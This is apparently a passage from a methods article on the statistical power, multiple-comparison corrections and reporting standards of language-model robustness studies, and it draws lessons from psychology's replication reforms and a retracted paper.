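Without a survey of robustness papers, individual cases can at least illustrate the range. The minimum detectable effect depends on the number of distinct items and the flip rate, and papers usually report the first. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 cover sets from 50 to 30,000 items:

- *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) made up to ten successive edits of three kinds to 50 programming problems, producing 11,853 combinations of model and prompt.
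- Bedi and colleagues altered 68 medical questions.
- Gourabathina and colleagues made 800 versions of 200 medical cases and collected 28,800 answers. They changed gender or style in 100 of the cases and format in the other 100.
- Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested 164 programming problems with 27 prompts on five models, for 22,140 answers.
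- Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, added typos, synonyms and other changes to 210 problems from the benchmark MHPP and a few hundred from another, BigCodeBench.
- Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, changed prompt formats, stopping rules and scoring rules on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, the largest with 30,000 questions.

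The table gives the smallest drop, in points, that a comparison of two conditions would detect with 80% power at the 5% level. The calculation assumes that items are independent and that each has one result per condition. The questions used by Gourabathina and colleagues have no answer key, so for their study the table gives the smallest detectable shift in how often a model recommends a treatment.

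| Study | Distinct items | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 14% | Flip rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small Edits, Big Consequences* | 50 | none | 14* | 20 |
| Bedi and colleagues | 68 | none | 12* | 18 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 100 | none | 10 | 15 |
| Jadhav and colleagues | 164 | 4.8* | 8.0 | 12 |
| Liu and colleagues, MHPP | 210 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Berriche and colleagues, largest set | 30,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

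As in the earlier table of minimum detectable drops, an asterisk marks designs with ten or fewer expected discordant pairs, and "none" means no possible drop is reliably detectable.

At a flip rate of 14%, five of the six designs would often miss a 5-point drop. This is not a flaw in a study whose effects are much larger, and most of the drops that Bedi and colleagues found exceed the 12 points in their row. The six designs are not a random sample, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of robustness papers has this problem.

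Which column applies depends on the study. One question Gourabathina and colleagues asked was whether patients could manage their condition at home, and the models almost never answered yes. Few answers could change, so the 5% column is probably the most relevant for that question. The researchers also used a stricter significance level of 1%, which raises the 10 points in the middle column to 12. Averaging their three runs per question would lower these figures somewhat.

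### When thousands of answers come from 200 problems

Liu and colleagues applied each of seven perturbations to every problem, which produced thousands of answers per model. They write that "This provides high statistical power for detecting main effects." But the extra answers come from the same problems, so they don't remove the noise from sampling problems. For a single perturbation on MHPP, the minimum detectable drop is about 7 points at a flip rate of 14%. DeepSeek-Coder, one of their models, solved only 25.2% of these problems before perturbation, so it would have to lose more than a quarter of its correct answers for the drop to be detectable.

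Treating answers to the same problem as independent can also make a p-value far too small. Liu and colleagues sorted the models' written reasoning into three patterns of change and tested whether the patterns were related to success. They found a weak but highly significant association (p = 0.000002). The reported statistics imply that the test used about 2,900 pieces of reasoning from at most 508 problems. If results from the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be about 3.4 and the p-value would rise to about 0.02. The association might well remain significant in an analysis that accounts for this correlation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper suggests.

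Jadhav and colleagues used McNemar's test on individual problems, which avoids this mistake. They reported odds ratios, which divide losses by gains, so readers can recover the discordant pairs. In one comparison, they added an expert persona and moderately urgent wording to a request for a particular output format, and GPT-4o-mini lost 18 problems and gained 8, a drop of 6 points (p = 0.076). In the three comparisons with published ratios for the GPT-4o models, 16% to 18% of problems flipped, so the minimum detectable drop is about 9 points.

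The paper's main conclusion requires more data than measuring a simple drop between two scores. The paper reports that format, persona and urgency together lowered scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, with an excess of up to 12.2 points for GPT-4o-mini. Calculating this excess takes five scores, and the baseline score counts twice. If the scores vary independently apart from the shared difficulty of the problems, the standard error of the excess is twice that of a simple drop, or about 6.4 points. The minimum detectable excess is then about 18 points. The paper's significance tests compare one prompt with another, so they do not test the excess.

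All eight combinations of the three constraints showed an excess for GPT-4o-mini, averaging 7.6 points. This is weaker support than it appears, because all eight calculations use the same baseline score. If that score happened to be 3 points too low, every excess would be 6 points too large.

### A set large enough for small effects

The largest benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues can detect a drop as small as 0.6 points at a flip rate of 14%. Clustering could raise this minimum, since many of the benchmark's 30,000 questions may cover related material. If the clustering were as strong as Miller measured on the reading benchmark DROP, the minimum would be about 1.8 points, still far lower than for the other five studies.

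Eight questions would have been enough to detect the audit's most striking result, an 85.9-point rise in the score of one model, Qwen3.6. The benchmark's software had stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut the model off before it had answered anything. Removing this rule and giving the model room to finish produced the increase.

Larger question sets matter for detecting smaller effects. Changing the rule that extracts the final answer shifted scores for eight of the ten models, and the median shift was 1.3 points. A set of 30,000 questions is enough to detect a shift of that size if clustering is mild. The smallest benchmark in the same audit has only 100 questions, so a 1.3-point shift there amounts to one or two answers.

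## Multiple comparisons, flexible analysis and psychology's reforms

A larger test set makes each comparison more reliable, but most robustness studies make several comparisons. The 27 prompts and five models that Jadhav and colleagues used, for example, allow 130 comparisons with a baseline prompt. If no prompt had any effect, six or seven of those would be significant at the 5% level on average. An evaluator who also chooses prompts, scoring rules and exclusions after seeing results can produce further false positives without noticing. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 2010s, and some of their remedies suit model evaluation better than others.

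### How false positives accumulate

When a perturbation is harmless, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly giving no significant result. The chance that 20 independent tests of harmless perturbations all give no significant result is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one perturbation looks harmful.

Real comparisons usually share data, so they are not independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. Six independent tests would give at least one false positive 26% of the time, but in the simulation this happened 19% of the time, because the pairs have models in common. Perturbation tests also overlap, since every drop is measured from the same original score, so false positives tend to occur together. The average is still one false positive for every 20 harmless perturbations.

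### Three corrections

Suppose an evaluator tests six perturbations and sorts them by p-value. Without a correction, five are significant. The table shows the limit each p-value has to meet under three common corrections.

| Perturbation | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Typos | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
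| Changed numbers | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Reordered options | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Paraphrase | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Changed names | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant results** | 5 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies that limit to all of them. Only the irrelevant sentence passes.

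Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the effect of typos is significant, but the effect of changed numbers is not, so none of the effects with larger p-values are either. Like Bonferroni, Holm keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for its simplicity.

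The third column uses the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate. This rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results. The limit for each p-value is its rank, counting from the smallest, times 0.05/6. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, here 0.030, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. The method is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

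Holm's correction is suitable when a paper will claim that "this model is fragile to typos", because even one such false claim does damage. Controlling the false discovery rate is better suited to a screening study, where an evaluator tries many perturbations to decide which deserve a larger test and an occasional false positive does little harm.

The evaluator also has to decide which tests to count. Kotawala chose the groups of comparisons before looking at any p-values. The groups were either the nine pairs of neighbours in a ranking of ten models or all 45 possible pairs. A robustness study should count every perturbation and model it tested for its claim, including any the paper doesn't report.

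### What a correction costs

A stricter limit requires more data. The table below applies the Bonferroni limit to the worked example from earlier sections, which has a flip rate of 14% and a true drop of 6 points. The last column gives the smallest number of discordant pairs that can be significant in the exact McNemar test if all of them are losses.

| Tests | Chance of a false positive, if independent | Items for 80% power | Fewest discordant pairs |
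|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 300 | 6 |
| 6 | 26% | 460 | 8 |
| 20 | 64% | 570 | 10 |
| 40 | 87% | 630 | 11 |

The number of items needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons require about 2.1 times as many items as a single test with the Bonferroni correction, and no more than that with Holm. In his 40 comparisons between open models, the benchmarks could not reliably detect 11 of the gaps before correction and 14 after it.

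Correcting for multiple comparisons is a modest burden for a benchmark with thousands of items, but a heavy one for a small evaluation that cannot add more. With 100 items and six tests, the correction lowers the power to detect a 6-point drop from 37% to about 16%. If 14 pairs are discordant, the exact test would require a split of 13 to 1 to reach significance, which is a drop of 12 points. In the reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic, only one of eight significant drops remained significant after Holm's correction.

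Running fewer tests is usually the better solution. An evaluator can name one main comparison in advance, test it at the full 5% level, and label everything else exploratory. An evaluator can also start with a single overall test of whether any of the conditions differ, which Mandujano Reyes recommends for comparing several models. In his simulation, the overall test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time. A significant overall result does not identify which conditions differ, so the follow-up tests still need a correction.

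### Choices that act like hidden tests

Corrections work only if the evaluator knows how many tests there were. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, drew attention to "researcher degrees of freedom", the many decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data. A robustness evaluator has plenty of them:

- **Perturbations:** trying ten and writing up the four that lowered scores.
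- **Prompts:** rewording the instruction until the results "look sensible".
- **Answer parser:** accepting only "B", or also "the answer is (b)".
- **Exclusions:** dropping refusals, timeouts or paraphrases that seem ambiguous.
- **Models:** leaving out one that behaved oddly.
- **Stopping point:** adding items when p is 0.08, but not when it is 0.04.

Each decision can be reasonable and still bias the result. In the worked example, the model lost 10 items and gained 4, which gave an exact p-value of 0.18. Suppose the evaluator wonders why paraphrasing would help, reads the four gained items, and finds two where the paraphrase cleared up a confusing sentence. Those two pairs seem unfair, so the evaluator removes them. The split is now 10 to 2, and the p-value is 0.039. The evaluator has been honest, but would probably not have read the gains so closely if the first p-value had been 0.03.

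Simmons and colleagues think most such behaviour is innocent. Researchers face ambiguous decisions and want a significant result, and people are good at convincing themselves that the convenient option is the right one. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers' cutoffs for discarding reaction times as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and that researchers also used several other rules. No rule was clearly wrong, so researchers could easily justify any of them.

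To show how far this can go, they ran two experiments. In the first, 30 students heard either a children's song or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the children's song reported feeling older (p = 0.033). In the second, 20 students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or the same instrumental. Based on their birth dates, and after adjusting for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The data and statistical tests were genuine, but undisclosed flexibility had produced an impossible finding, since a song cannot change when someone was born.

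Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. Each simulated researcher compared groups of 20 people and reported a finding if any of several analyses was significant at the 5% level. The last column of the table below adds a comparable choice in a robustness test.

| Flexibility | False positives | Comparable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Two scoring rules |
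| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More items after a near miss |
| With or without gender in the analysis | 11.7% | With or without a control for question length |
| Three conditions, reported in any combination | 12.6% | Light, medium or heavy typos |
| All four | 60.7% | |

Together, four small choices left open to the researcher make a false finding more likely than not. The pattern would be the same in a paired test, though the exact rates would differ.

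Many researchers underestimate the effect of choosing when to stop collecting data. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests each time they add one person to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time. An evaluator who tests after every 100 items, up to 500, gets one about 14% of the time.

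Checking results early is acceptable if the evaluator plans for it. With five evenly spaced looks, requiring p below about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Leaderboards have no planned end, so they need a method that stays valid whenever someone looks. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Kotawala found that such a method needs about 2.15 times as many items as a single planned test.

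### Low power and failed replications

Flexible analysis does more harm where studies are small, because few of the significant results then come from real effects. In *Power failure* (2013), Button and colleagues calculated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, using the combined estimate from a meta-analysis of each topic as the true effect. The median was 21%. For neuroimaging it was 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*.

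Power varied a lot around that single median. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the same studies and found several distinct groups. Power was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect, and it differed widely between subfields. If a true effect is almost zero, even a huge study has power of little more than 5%, so some of the low figures may reflect absent effects rather than small samples. In a survey of robustness papers, low power could likewise reflect either harmless perturbations or small samples.

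In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 contributors repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. To limit cherry-picking, teams chose from small batches of articles and by default repeated the last study in the article they chose. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered those plans publicly before collecting data.

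Of the original studies, 97% reported a significant result, compared with only 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect the original effects. If the original estimates had been accurate, about 89 of the 97 significant results should have replicated, but only 35 did.

The 64% of original findings that did not replicate were not necessarily false. Some replications may have differed from the originals in ways that affected the results, and an estimate can be exaggerated even when there is a real, smaller effect. Half of the cognitive psychology findings replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology, possibly because cognitive psychologists more often test the same people in every condition and so benefit from pairing.

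A larger project has since found similar problems across the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals. By the usual criterion, a significant result in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

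*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) measured how much conclusions depend on the analyst. For each of 100 studies, at least five people independently reanalysed the original data for one claim. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The analysts were checking someone else's claim, so a personal wish for a significant result is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Evaluators of language models should expect similar disagreement if they give the same raw outputs to five colleagues.

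### What the reforms changed

Simmons and colleagues initially proposed disclosure. Authors would fix a stopping rule in advance, collect at least 20 observations per condition, and list every variable and condition. They would also report the results with excluded observations included and without control variables. The minimum of 20 is far too low for most robustness tests, but the other requirements apply almost unchanged. *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) later put the most emphasis on preregistration, a stronger measure.

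Researchers preregister a study by publishing a time-stamped plan with their hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analysis before they collect data. Schäfer and Schwarz reported in 2019 that 64% of preregistered psychology papers had positive results, with a median effect of 0.16, compared with 79% and 0.36 for other papers. Their preregistered group included registered reports, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing a plan alone.

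For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the data exist and commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 psychology registered reports with the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the gap. But 96% is implausible as an unbiased success rate, because studies with 80% power would confirm only 80% of their hypotheses even if every hypothesis were true.

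A sample-size justification states how researchers chose the number of participants, whether by a power calculation or by what their budget allowed. Its effect is hard to separate from that of preregistration, because researchers usually include it in a preregistered plan. It does make it harder for them to stop collecting data when the results happen to look good and then present that sample size as planned.

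In a multi-site replication, several laboratories run the same protocol. This produces a large combined sample, and researchers can compare sites to see whether a result depends on local conditions. The main effect of these projects has been to change how much psychologists trust older findings. Open data lets outsiders check a result without repeating the study. The reanalysis of 100 studies, for example, required the original data.

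It is less clear that the reforms have made published findings more reliable overall. The 2026 replication project found no significant change in replication rates across papers published from 2009 to 2018, when the reforms were spreading. With 164 papers over ten years, it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### A retracted success story

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper, since retracted, that appeared to give direct evidence that the reforms work. Researchers had used preregistration, large samples and open methods to establish 16 new findings, and reported a replication rate of 86%. Other projects had found rates between 30% and 70%, according to a news story reposted as *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented the paper as a sign that high rigour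 is achievable even in complex social research.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The *Retraction Note* by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues lists among its authors Brian Nosek, the director of the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*. The editors' reasons included "lack of transparency and misstatement of the hypotheses and predictions". They also found that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had not preregistered the main ones, although they wrote in the paper that they had.

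Bak-Coleman and Devezer had raised these problems in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. The project originally set out to study whether effects decline as scientists investigate them, and replicability became its main focus later.

Jessica (2024), a computer scientist whom the journal asked to review the case, describes it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. She found that the paper sometimes counted pilot studies as the "original discoveries" and sometimes the later confirmatory ones, so it was unclear which effects had replicated so well. The paper also claimed preregistrations for the pilots, but she could find only a handful. Earlier reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication.

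The retraction removes one piece of evidence for the reforms but does not show that they fail. It also supports the case for open materials, because the critics found the discrepancies by comparing the paper with project documents its authors had put online.

### What transfers to model evaluation

Replication is much cheaper for evaluators than for psychologists, who need new participants. Długosz and colleagues could rerun 20 models to check one benchmark. Evaluators can also share the result for every item without exposing anyone's private data. Kotawala reanalysed item-level scores from a public leaderboard, and Mandujano Reyes used cached MMLU-Pro answers, so neither had to run the models again.

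A psychologist who replicates a study recruits new people. The equivalent for a robustness claim is testing the model on new items, so rerunning the old items is not the same kind of replication.

A company can also withdraw a hosted model or replace it under the same name. For this reason, Kotawala treats his own comparison of hosted models as an illustration. Evaluators should therefore save the full outputs, because a year later there may be nothing else left to check.

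Preregistration is harder to enforce for language model evaluations than for psychology experiments. A psychologist needs weeks to collect data, so a dated plan gives some assurance that the plan came before the results. A small robustness test may take an hour, so an evaluator can run it, adjust the prompt and the parser, run it again, and only then register a plan. Honest evaluators can report how many pilot runs they made and on which items. For stronger assurance, they can register the plan before a model's release or have someone else write the final items after registration.

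Publishing test items can undermine a later replication, because the items may end up in the training data of the next models. High scores from those models would then be weak evidence of robustness. One compromise is to publish the item-level results and the program that generates variants, but keep some items private. If the evaluator also publishes a cryptographic hash of the private items, which is a short fingerprint of the file, they can prove later that nobody changed them.

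### Existing guidance and compliance

Miller gives five recommendations for language-model evaluations: report standard errors, adjust them for clusters, reduce run-to-run noise, compare models item by item, and calculate power. He also suggests reporting the number of items and clusters next to each score, and the correlation next to each difference. His advice covers one planned comparison well but leaves out multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes and Kotawala both cover them, and Kotawala also covers repeated looks at the data as it grows. None of the three gives a procedure for disclosing discarded prompts, parsers or perturbations, the problem psychologists worked on hardest.

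The 2026 NIST report on statistical models recommends that evaluators separate claims about the questions in a benchmark from claims about similar questions. REFORMS, a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, covers leakage between training and test data, uncertainty, and the limits of generalisation. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether authors report error bars or other information about statistical significance, and authors may answer no with an explanation. Miller's advice is the most directly usable for a small robustness study, supplemented by Holm's correction and the disclosure rules of Simmons and colleagues.

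Evaluators do not seem to follow such advice consistently, since most benchmark papers still compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even when papers report intervals, the intervals can be wrong, and a checklist that only requires error bars would not catch this. Miller credits Meta's Llama 3 report as a rare example with confidence intervals, but found that it used the formula for right-or-wrong scores even where answers earned partial credit, which made some intervals too wide. Its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because they ignored the clustering of questions by passage.

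### Objections to thresholds and preregistration

Some statisticians object that significance thresholds create false certainty, and corrections for multiple tests only move the threshold. In Mandujano Reyes's study, the corrected threshold was 0.0033. The difference between one pair of models met it in a paired test but narrowly missed it in a mixed-effects model, with a p-value of 0.0034, though both analyses were defensible. The 2026 replication project shows the same weakness on a larger scale, with success rates ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 yes-or-no criteria.

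The objection is a good reason to report every drop with its interval instead of sorting results into "fragile" and "robust", but evaluators still need to account for selection. Suppose ten harmless perturbations each have a flip rate of 14% on 100 items, and their measured drops vary independently. The largest drop will average almost 6 points. An evaluator who reports only that drop will mislead readers, even without calculating a p-value. Thresholds also remain useful when someone has to decide something, such as whether to release a model, provided they set the threshold beforehand.

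Another objection to preregistration is that it slows exploration. Much of what evaluators know about fragile models came from people trying odd prompts to see what happened, and nobody could have planned those prompts in advance. Simmons and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that making every decision beforehand is sometimes impractical.

But a plan restricts only the results that the evaluator presents as confirmed. An evaluator can explore on one set of items and then test the most promising perturbation on another, which takes little time when runs need little compute. However, splitting 100 items in half leaves only 50 for confirmation, and the smallest drop that 50 items can detect is about 14 points at best. It is better to write new items for the confirmation, or to explore on a different model.

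Jessica more fundamentally doubts that preregistration and open materials can turn results into solid science, and worries that researchers adopt them as rituals. Gelman, in a comment on her post, agrees that such practices "don't turn bad science into good science", but thinks they make it harder to get apparently strong results from a bad study, which reduces the incentive to run one. His view seems right for robustness tests too. A preregistered plan cannot fix faulty paraphrases or errors in an answer key, but it stops an evaluator from choosing the parser that makes those faults look like fragility.

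### A reporting list for small robustness studies

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| How the items were chosen, and what wider set they represent | Generalising to unlike items, or creating a drop by keeping only items first answered correctly |
| Numbers of distinct items, templates, wordings and answers per item | Counting variants or repeats as independent evidence |
| Items lost and gained under each perturbation | Using an unpaired test, or hiding flips behind a small net drop |
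| Flip rate in a control run | Mistaking run-to-run noise for fragility |
| The smallest drop that matters, the power to detect it, and an interval for the observed drop | Reading a nonsignificant result as proof of robustness |
| Every perturbation, prompt and model tried, with the correction used | Presenting the largest of many chance drops as a finding |
| The stopping rule, and when it was set | Stopping at a lucky moment |
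| Exclusions and scoring rules, with results under the alternatives | Producing a drop through the choice of items or parser |
| The date of the plan, and all earlier pilot runs | Presenting an exploratory result as a confirmed prediction |
| Item-level outputs, model version, settings and dates | Leaving a result that nobody can check once the model is gone |
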